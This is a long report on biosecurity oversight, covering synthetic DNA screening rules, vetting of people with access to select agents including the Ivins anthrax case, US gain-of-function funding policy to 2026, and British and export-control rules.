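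Screening also costs money, and a company that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. This helps to explain why several large American suppliers support a legal requirement, which would bind their competitors too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

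### Which screening rules are binding

In late 2026, the United States has a screening requirement that is still coming into force, the European Union has a proposal, and Britain has voluntary guidance.

#### United States

A 2024 American framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the new policy did not appear until 5 November 2026 and will not take full effect until October 2027. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what those suppliers must do.

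- Submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to screening by a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified.
- Check customers' identities and report flagged orders to the authorities.
- Keep records for at least eight years.
- Sell only benchtop machines that refuse any job a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.

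NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems with simulated suspicious orders, which should expose the kind of failure that Zakaria and colleagues describe. A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the institution.

The policy applies through government grants, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that these laboratories do a quarter of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells to both grant-funded and private customers may screen them all, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither has become law.

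Biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy with reservations. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of coverage in the journal *Science*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder but warned that some important terms were vague. Gigi Gronvall, who two decades earlier had endorsed licensing biologists, noted that scientists can modify existing DNA without ordering any. She was also concerned about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or replace them.

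#### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's October 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers orders, customers and benchtop machines. It has no enforcement mechanism, and a later government policy paper calls it voluntary. A British supplier that ignores it breaks no screening law, although export controls and rules on particular pathogens still apply.

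The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. The requirement would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever its customers are, and so cover the private buyers that the American policy misses. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to five per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

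American rules may also affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and any foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded buyers there will have to meet the new standard. China has no national screening policy, but some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the international consortium and say that they screen.

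## Vetting people who handle dangerous materials

An inventory gives little protection against an insider, so a pathogen's security also depends on the people who can reach it. The United States vets those people for trustworthiness rather than skill. When reviewers find an old offence, though, the Federal Select Agent Program suggests that they also consider how well the person has worked or studied since.

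The vetting has three layers: a statutory list of people who may not have access to any select agent, an FBI check against that list, and, for Tier 1 agents, the institution's own continuing assessment.

### Restricted persons

The USA PATRIOT Act calls the people it bars from select agents restricted persons. The present definition, as the Federal Select Agent Program sets it out, covers anyone who:

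- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a record of commitment to a mental institution, or of a formal ruling that a mental condition makes them dangerous or unable to manage their affairs
- is a citizen of a country that the US government lists as a repeated supporter of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government
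- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Officials may also refuse someone a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation, or acting as a foreign power's agent.

The mental health category is narrower than many researchers feared. According to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), it does not cover people merely because they have depression or bipolar disorder, or because they chose to have treatment, even in hospital.

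The rules are rigid in other respects. The National Research Council noted that an old conviction counts as much as a recent one and officials cannot consider extenuating circumstances. Officials deciding on a security clearance can consider them. The council recommended keeping the check but letting people explain the circumstances on appeal. At the time, appeals only corrected factual errors, and the programme still requires an appeal to state its factual basis.

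The law restricts access to select agents, which the programme defines as having an agent or being able to get hold of it. A microbiologist who is a restricted person can therefore still publish, teach and work with unlisted microbes. They can even enter a room where colleagues use select agents, provided that the staff have first secured the agents and an approved person escorts them throughout.

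### The FBI check

An applicant for access to select agents fills in a form and supplies fingerprints. Staff at an FBI office in West Virginia then search criminal, immigration, military, mental health and counterterrorism records, and the select agent programme makes the final decision. Approval lasts at most three years, and the FBI keeps checking for new problems during that time. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reported in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that the FBI learns automatically when police arrest and fingerprint an approved person, and that it had begun to recheck names about every six months.

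In 2003 the Department of Defense asked the FBI to waive its security risk assessment for 400 of the department's people who already had security clearances. The FBI and other agencies refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the FBI searched some terrorism and immigration databases that clearance investigators did not routinely use. The FBI check relied on records, however, while investigators for a top-secret clearance interviewed references and former spouses. A records check will miss anything that was never recorded, and it may miss crimes committed in other countries.

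The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 8,902 people had current assessments and approval for access at the end of 2024. That year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people whom the FBI had identified as restricted persons. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

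The refusal rate has been low. By December 2004 the FBI had processed 12,982 applications and restricted 72 people, most of them for serious convictions. One was an agent of a foreign power, and none had a recorded link to terrorism. The National Research Council later counted 192 rejections among 31,349 applications, about 0.6 per cent. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 succeeded, so some of the original findings must have been mistaken.

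These figures do not show whether the check works. The low number of refusals might mean that the check is too lenient, or that employers screen out unsuitable people before they apply. The check may also deter people who expect to fail it. As the National Research Council observed, nobody knows how many applicants are dangerous, so there is nothing to compare the refusals with.

### Looking for one person in 10,000

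If dangerous people are very rare, even a fairly accurate check will flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose that one approved person in 10,000 would deliberately misuse a select agent, and that some new check catches half of these people while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. Applied to the 8,902 people with access, it would give these results on average:

dangerous people caught = 8,902 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 ≈ 0.45

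innocent people flagged = 8,902 × 9,999/10,000 × 1/100 ≈ 89

On average, the check would flag about 89 innocent people and fewer than one dangerous person. There is a 41 per cent chance that nobody in the group being checked is dangerous. If the check flagged Hannah Boyd, the probability that she was dangerous would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. That might justify asking her more questions, but it would be a poor reason to end her career.

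The assumptions are only illustrative. If dangerous people were ten times as common, the check would flag about 20 innocent people for each dangerous one, instead of about 200. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of the assumed rate would have the same effect.

Making a check more sensitive usually causes more false alarms. The National Research Council illustrated this with an earlier calculation about polygraph (lie detector) tests on an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass.

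The council found that tests of honesty and dependability can predict ordinary misconduct at work, such as theft, but that no research had linked their results to the kinds of betrayal that matter for national security. Tests for mental disorders are even less promising for finding terrorists, since studies have found no more mental illness among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. The council also considered credit checks, because some spies have acted for money, but nobody could say how much debt should disqualify a person, and many trustworthy young scientists have large student loans.

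The FBI check causes fewer false alarms than such tests because it is mainly a search for recorded facts, such as convictions, not a prediction of behaviour. But most people with convictions would never misuse a pathogen, and a dangerous person with a clean record will pass.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The FBI concluded in 2008 that an insider, Bruce Ivins, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked for many years at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, in Maryland. Prosecutors intended to charge him, but he killed himself first, so no court tested the evidence.

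The scientific part of the case depended on a flask of anthrax spores in Ivins's care. Spores from the letters shared several unusual mutations with spores from the flask, and the FBI concluded that the flask was their source. Other scientists also had access to it, so investigators singled out Ivins using circumstantial evidence, including the hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the attacks.

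At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the laboratory work. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found weaknesses in how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Neither review cleared Ivins or set out to judge the rest of the case against him.

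The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had a security clearance at the time. Congress later introduced an FBI check for people who handle dangerous pathogens, and he must have passed that too, because he kept his access to anthrax until late 2007. If the FBI was right about him, its check approved the person who sent the letters while it was still investigating the crime. The FBI may have been wrong, in which case nobody knows who sent them or what vetting that person had passed.

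A panel of psychiatrists and other experts studied Ivins's medical records with a federal court's permission and reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance. It also found that the Army had failed to follow up available information. This suggests that following existing procedures diligently might have helped more than a new test. But the panel already knew that the FBI blamed Ivins, and a troubled history looks more like a warning after a crime than before it. Excluding everyone with a similar history would also keep out many harmless people.

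### Military and nuclear programmes

The Ivins case led officials to ask whether all laboratories with select agents should adopt the stricter vetting used in weapons programmes. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014) traces such vetting in research to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which directed the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people applying to work on nuclear weapons.

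Reliability programmes for nuclear and chemical weapons work can require much more than a records check. Among their measures, the NSABB listed psychological evaluations, polygraph tests, credit checks, reviews of complete medical records, and background investigations with interviews. People who pass typically face random drug tests, annual physical examinations and repeated psychological evaluations. They may also have to report their own problems and those of their colleagues.

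The Army set up a similar programme for biological agents after 2001. Under the 2009 rules that Berger and colleagues reproduce, applicants had to agree to let officials see their personnel, security and relevant medical records, with a limited exception for civilians' records of drug and alcohol abuse. An official had to disqualify anyone who was dependent on alcohol or drugs, had abused drugs in the previous five years, or had trafficked in them in the previous 15, although headquarters could grant exceptions. The official also had to disqualify anyone who could not wear the protective equipment correctly, a minimum standard of competence in a programme mostly about trust. Drug use is much easier to hide from the civilian check, which finds past use mainly through convictions and current use through the applicant's own answer on a form.

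The Army could also remove people temporarily for medical reasons, so supervisors could respond to a worrying change, such as a new illness or medication, without treating the person as a traitor.

#### The 2009 decision against a national programme

In May 2009 the NSABB concluded that a formal national reliability programme was "unnecessary at this time". Its main reasons were that the government had already tightened the select agent rules considerably, that there was too little evidence that the additional tests could identify dangerous insiders, and that the programme might do more harm than an insider would.

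The board feared that intrusive vetting would harm research on vaccines and treatments. Talented young scientists, who can choose other subjects, might avoid dangerous pathogens, or the research might move to countries with looser rules. The board also thought that such vetting might isolate the remaining researchers from other scientists and so increase the insider threat. Weapons scientists had worked under secrecy and strict security from the start, whereas most research on select agents was unclassified and much of it took place in universities.

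The board's point about weak evidence is persuasive, and the National Research Council reached a similar view of the tests later that year. The board's prediction that scientists would leave was plausible, but it too lacked firm evidence. The board also argued that employers must already be screening people well, because fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the FBI check, but a check that rarely detects dangerous people would produce the same figure.

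Instead of a national programme, the board recommended strengthening the FBI check and encouraging laboratory staff to take more responsibility for security. It also wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or divide it by risk, so that the strictest rules would not apply to every agent.

### Suitability programmes for Tier 1 agents

The government adopted a compromise. In July 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous select agents and set up the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel to advise on securing them. More than 60 government specialists scored the 82 agents and toxins then on the list against 20 criteria for the panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010). Those the panel put in the top tier had the potential for devastation, and they also tended to spread easily, to infect people in small doses, or to have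 attracted interest as weapons.

The panel proposed the suitability assessments that Boyd's institution had to make before and after giving people access. It did not recommend a particular psychological test, and said that any such test would need evidence that it worked for this purpose before being added to the rules or guidance. Revised regulations in 2012 made suitability programmes compulsory for people with access to Tier 1 agents.

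#### Before access

The institution's reviewers consider information that does not affect the FBI check. A minor conviction cannot make someone a restricted person, but the Federal Select Agent Program advises institutions to consider whether an applicant has tried to hide one. Several arrests might suggest instability even without a conviction. Reviewers should consider how long ago an incident happened and the applicant's circumstances at the time.

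Applicants for senior positions may face further checks. If Boyd applied to run a Tier 1 laboratory, her institution might look at complaints against her, how long her staff had stayed, and what they said when they left. These checks are sensible because she would have to notice when an employee was in trouble.

Each institution designs its own programme and must obey employment and privacy laws that vary between states, so one university might reject an applicant whom another would accept. Unlike the FBI, which has no discretion over a disqualifying conviction, reviewers can use their judgement, but it may be inconsistent or biased.

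#### After access

Monitoring continues after hiring because a trustworthy person can later develop an addiction, accept a bribe or come to hate their employer. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance reviews, occupational health evaluations and periodic checks of criminal records and visa status. If an institution learns from a review that someone has become a restricted person, it must end their access immediately.

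The duty to report concerns can also help the person they are about. If Boyd starts missing safety checks after a bereavement, she could tell the official responsible for compliance that she is not fit to work with the agent for now, or a colleague could report the problem. The institution might then move her to other work until she recovers.

Colleagues can notice changes that don't appear in any database. They can also mistake grief, eccentricity or an unfamiliar culture for a threat, and they may keep quiet if a report could ruin someone's career. The panel recommended that institutions protect people who report concerns from reprisal and give the accused a chance to respond. Berger and colleagues describe some scientific institutions that also let staff opt out of laboratory work without penalty when they feel ill or distracted. These measures reduce the harm from false alarms, which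 matters because nearly all reports will be about people who would never attack anyone.

### Evidence from the universities and the FBI

Many scientists remained sceptical while the government was designing these rules. *Competing Responsibilities?* (2010), a report of a meeting held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and two university associations, called on policymakers to show that security measures were necessary and could measurably reduce the risk.

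The same organisations met again in August 2013, this time with the FBI as a partner, after universities asked for help in designing suitability programmes. In their account of the meeting, Berger and colleagues acknowledged that the effectiveness of most security programmes is extremely hard to measure. They suggested tracking whether staff reported more problems, whether institutions stayed interested, and whether a programme had prevented or reduced threats. The first two measures can show that a programme is active, but an institution can receive more reports without becoming safer.

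Participants at the meeting were also wary of psychological screening. Researchers had not firmly linked specific mental disorders to specific threats, except for certain personality disorders. Predicting violence would also require tracking changes in a person's circumstances, which an occasional test cannot do. Berger and colleagues thought psychological assessments could still be useful if they let employees discuss problems without fear of punishment.

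They nevertheless concluded that institutions needed to vet staff and continue to assess them. They offered no figures for attacks prevented, so they were judging what was prudent more than reporting results. Their conclusion is reasonable for the most dangerous agents, since a single insider could do enormous harm and the rules cover a limited number of people. Vetting microbiologists in general would be harder to defend, because it would mean investigating many more innocent people, and a much smaller share of those investigated would have access to anything that could cause a disaster.

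Vetting can also make the work worse or less secure. Berger and colleagues warned that a badly designed programme could reduce the number of capable staff, or turn resentful scientists into the security risks it was supposed to prevent. They added that some of the traits that worry security officers may also make researchers creative and willing to take risks.

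## Rules on classes of experiment

Unlike vetting, which assesses the scientist, rules on classes of experiment apply to the planned work. A Nobel laureate and a new student need the same approval for the same risky experiment, and either may do harmless work on the same microbe without that approval.

Such rules can catch dangers that vetting misses, because an honest and careful scientist can still make something dangerous, as the mousepox team did. But somebody has to judge the experiment by its likely result before anyone knows the actual one.

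### From recombinant DNA to a funding ban

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to pause certain experiments voluntarily. Scientists met the next year at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume, and NIH issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by hazard, set a level of physical containment for each, and banned a few. Local committees, forerunners of the one that reviewed Hannah Boyd's project, checked the plans. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience with the technique eased early fears.

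The guidelines dealt with accidents. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report, dealt with misuse. It is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that wrote it. It described seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a pathogen spread more easily or making a vaccine ineffective. The committee recommended that existing local committees review these experiments before they began, but it did not want to ban them. It also proposed the national advisory board that became the NSABB.

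The government had no general policy on such experiments until 2012. By then two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The NSABB first advised journals to leave out some details. Months later that compromise had become unworkable, and the board had to choose between full publication and none, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). It favoured publication. The experiments were already finished, so the board could influence only how the results were shared.

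The policies that followed moved review to an earlier stage, and each changed what would trigger it.

| Policy | Work that needed extra review | Main reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Work with any of 15 listed agents that might have one of seven effects | The federal agency paying for it |
| 2014 | The same | The university, then the funding agency |
| 2017 | Work likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen | A panel in the health department |
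| 2024 | Work with a much longer list of agents, and work that might make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic | The university and funding agency, with a departmental review for possible pandemic pathogens |

The government also stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses from 2014 until the 2017 system was ready. By January 2023, only three lines of research, all on influenza, had met that system's threshold for review, the public radio station WFDD (2023) reported. The 2024 policy was meant to cover more, although it was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

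NIH planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. In June NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organizations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

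### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. government will not fund an experiment that meets both parts of its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The experiment must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. In general terms, these are:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
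- helping it survive or spread
- changing what it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out.

The work must also be capable of seriously harming society. The policy's examples of such harm include trade losses in an important farm product and a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly. Adapting a mild cold virus to grow in mice changes what it can infect but is unlikely to cause a disaster, so that work should fall outside the definition.

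The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but that policy applied them to only 15 agents and required review where the new one denies funding. The 2026 policy also names mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all living things, but scientists disagree about whether it is too early for a ban, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*.

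Work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and to serious harm, may still receive federal money if a national review body first confirms that it does not meet the full definition. The scientists must submit a plan that changes the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. They cannot offer instead to do the dangerous version in a more secure laboratory. This is much stricter than the 1976 guidelines, which allowed most hazardous experiments under strong enough containment.

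A footnote to the definition complicates the ban with an instruction to weigh the possible harm against any contribution to vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. One official could conclude from this that a sufficiently useful experiment is not dangerous gain-of-function research at all, while another could refuse the same experiment because of its outcome.

### How a proposal goes through review

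Suppose Boyd wants federal money to study how a virus might escape a new antibody treatment. She must first decide whether her plan meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research, and attest to her answer in writing. Her university must certify that the application is truthful.

If she answers that the work might qualify, she takes it to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge the work and no conflict of interest. She and the committee analyse the risks and benefits before she applies for funding. If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for removing the danger, and the agency sends both to the national body.

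The whole government is to have one such body, whose members will include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists and law enforcement specialists. It will aim to answer within 90 days, or 30 when a declared emergency or national security makes the work urgent. According to 虎嗅网, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that funding agencies would no longer be assessing their own work. This is only partly true, because the agencies set up the body, officials may sit on it, and it can only recommend a decision, which the agency then makes.

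If Boyd gets the money, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. She must also watch for unexpected results. If the work begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, she has to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

Most biologists will attest that their work does not qualify, and most of those answers will be correct. The funding agency is supposed to look for mistakes, and the national body may also audit up to 25 per cent of the negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audited that many, a scientist who gave four false answers would have roughly a two in three chance of at least one audit:

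1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

The policy caps audits at 25 per cent of attestations, though, and does not require any. If the body examined 1 per cent, the same scientist's chance would be about 4 per cent. NIH alone funds thousands of new projects a year, so one body would struggle to audit a quarter of all attestations carefully.

The penalties are severe enough to matter even if audits are rare. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains money through false statements.

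The five-year penalty may also apply to someone who, by honest mistake, fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. This gives Boyd a good reason to ask for review when she is unsure, but also a reason to choose a safer subject, even if her original idea was harmless and useful.

### From a list of agents to a judgement of risk

Under the 2012 policy, a scientist could quickly check whether a microbe was one of the 15 listed agents. Mousepox was not, so the Australian experiment would have escaped review. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the 2026 policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the work's possible consequences. The new policy can apply to any microbe or biological toxin capable of harming people, animals, plants or the environment, including organisms too new to be on any list.

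The policy relies on what relevant experts would expect instead of a list. Research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if people with expertise in that kind of work would generally expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They do not have to be confident that it will happen. An outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

This leaves three levels of risk. A substantial risk of a listed outcome can rule out funding, a non-trivial one can lead to review, and a remote one does neither. The policy gives no numbers for these levels. If an experiment had a 5 per cent chance of making a flu virus spread more easily, one panel might call that risk substantial because a pandemic would be destructive, and another might call it non-trivial.

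Judging projects separately can also hide the total risk. If 40 laboratories each run an independent experiment with a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous result, the chance that at least one laboratory gets a dangerous result is about 55 per cent.

The answer also depends on which experts reviewers ask. The mousepox result surprised the team that produced it, but Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001 that earlier research had made it predictable. Pest control specialists might therefore have approved an experiment that specialists in viral immunity would have objected to. Hindsight makes any result look more predictable, but a university committee would still do better with a member who knows the relevant field.

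Early experience suggests that officials can read broad definitions very broadly. In 2025 NIH paused 40 projects under the executive order, which used similar wording. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, Huxiu reports, although the disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. The new review body might be more selective, but a rule that covered only a list of pandemic viruses would have spared those projects.

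### What the policy does not reach

Because the ban is a condition of federal funding, the U.S. government only "strongly" encourages organisations without such funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting it later. Universities and companies that already receive federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function research among their privately funded projects and report it every year, but the policy does not forbid that research.

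Officials can change funding terms without waiting for Congress. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science, which is a reason to want flexible oversight. But the next administration can change the terms just as easily. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would establish a review board by law, though the board would still review only federally funded work. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

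The policy is stricter about foreign partners. It bars federal money for life sciences research in a country of concern, however safe the experiment, and for research outside the United States that involves an institution or individual of concern. These bans depend more on place and affiliation than on the type of experiment. For other research abroad, the funding agency must assess the risk and whether the institution can oversee the work properly.

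#### Computational research

The exemption for purely computational research lets scientists develop biological software and even use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or individual of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, or to modify an existing one according to the design. It would apply whether a person or an AI model produced the design.

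The exemption has a sensible basis, because a design cannot infect anyone, many designs would not work, and the same software may help to develop vaccines. A rule against designing agents would also be hard to enforce, because the work needs no special laboratory. But somebody else could copy and build a successful design, perhaps in a country with no such policy. Elsewhere in the document, the government includes information hazards in its definition of serious societal harm. The exemption therefore relies on later controls, such as DNA screening, to stop the wrong people from turning a design into an organism.

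The exemption does not seem to remove the need for an attestation. Everyone who applies for federal money for life sciences research must make one, and the policy's definition of that research includes bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data).

### Critics and supporters

Much of the criticism concerns uncertainty, and some comes from people who want strict rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long campaigned for more control over risky pathogen research. He cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he worked at the time. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the ways officials might apply the July 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

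Gigi Gronvall, now at Johns Hopkins University, is more hostile and told Reardon that she thought the government intended to "put a chill on" all kinds of infectious disease research. She added that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Gronvall does not object to oversight itself. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy because it seemed to recognise the value of research needed in a crisis (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

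The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards but would rather spend money on safe facilities and training in the US than prohibit research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Segal also worried that the penalties would drive scientists away from valuable work.

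The government has been the policy's most enthusiastic supporter. It argues that the benefits of some experiments can never justify the risk, so no containment plan or researcher's reputation should make them eligible for public money. This argument is strong when the work might start a pandemic, because a single accident could kill more people than the knowledge was likely to save. It is much weaker for slow-spreading, treatable diseases. Reviewers could separate the two cases by carefully applying the policy's requirement of serious societal harm.

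### Progress by late 2026

The policy gave the government 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the national review body. 虎嗅网 gives the deadline as 26 October, 90 days after the White House published the document. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, but another passage in the policy gives them 180 days, which would move the deadline to mid-January 2027.

NIH had not issued its guidance by late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers. Projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous were still on hold. The government does not appear to have announced the review body's members either, although the policy requires it to name them. NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to lift the suspension once both the guidance and the review body were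 in place. Until then, scientists cannot use the procedure that might clear their paused projects, and some have waited more than a year.

### The draft NIH biosafety policy

The replacement that NIH proposed in August 2026 for its genetic engineering guidelines is separate from the July policy. Biosafety committees mainly ask how scientists can do an experiment without infecting themselves or releasing anything, whereas the July policy concerns whether the government should pay for it.

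Under the present guidelines, inserting a gene into a fairly harmless virus may require the committee's approval even when growing a more dangerous, unmodified virus does not. The draft would cover both, along with toxins and prions, which are misfolded proteins that can cause disease. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also promises less red tape for low-risk work, so the new policy could be lighter for many geneticists despite its wider scope.

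Under the draft, institutions would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would need to approve every four years. They would report confirmed or possible laboratory infections, any release that might endanger the community, and every incident at the two highest containment levels. The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

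### Britain's rules on genetic modification

Britain regulates genetic modification in the laboratory by law, whoever funds it. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone who plans to modify a microbe must assess the risk to people and the environment and assign the work to one of four classes, from class 1 (little or no risk) to class 4 (high risk). The laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, before it first does any such work. For class 3 or 4 work, it must also wait for the regulator's consent, which can take up to 90 days. A breach can be a criminal offence for private companies and universities alike.

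British scientists therefore cannot avoid review by finding a private sponsor. But the regulations concern containment, and the regulator can consent to hazardous work if the precautions are good enough. Britain has no equivalent of the American funding ban. Funding bodies do most of the oversight of deliberate misuse, and several ask applicants to consider whether others could misuse their research. So a privately funded British scientist faces little more oversight of misuse than a privately funded American one.

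Whether the 2014 regulations cover an experiment depends on the technique used, as it does under the present NIH guidelines. A scientist can sometimes make a virus more dangerous without genetic engineering, by passing it repeatedly from animal to animal and letting it evolve. That experiment would not count as genetic modification under the regulations, though other British safety rules cover work with dangerous pathogens. The American policy could cover the experiment, because the policy's definition depends on the outcome.

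## Rules on teaching and transferring know-how

A scientist can pass on a dangerous capability without running an experiment or handing over any material. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers back to Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on them. Controls on know-how have to apply before anyone shares it because, as the British minister Seema Malhotra said in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered."

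### American deemed-export rules

US export rules cover goods and also technology, which means the information someone needs to develop, make, use or repair an item. A company that emails controlled plans to an engineer in Shanghai has exported them. If it shows the same plans to a Chinese engineer in its Boston office, that also counts as an export to China.

An employer or university needs a licence to release controlled technology to a foreign national if sending that technology to the person's home country would require one, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023). The home country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

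Suppose Hannah Boyd's laboratory holds a company's confidential design for a piece of controlled equipment. She can explain it to an American student on their first day without a licence, but she might need one to explain it to a visiting Chinese professor, unless the professor has permanent US residence.

The legal risk falls mainly on whoever shares the technology. Criminal violations can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Separate State Department rules cover military technology. In 2008, a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of violating those rules by giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

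The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's system, processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. That total covers goods and software as well as knowledge shared with foreign nationals.

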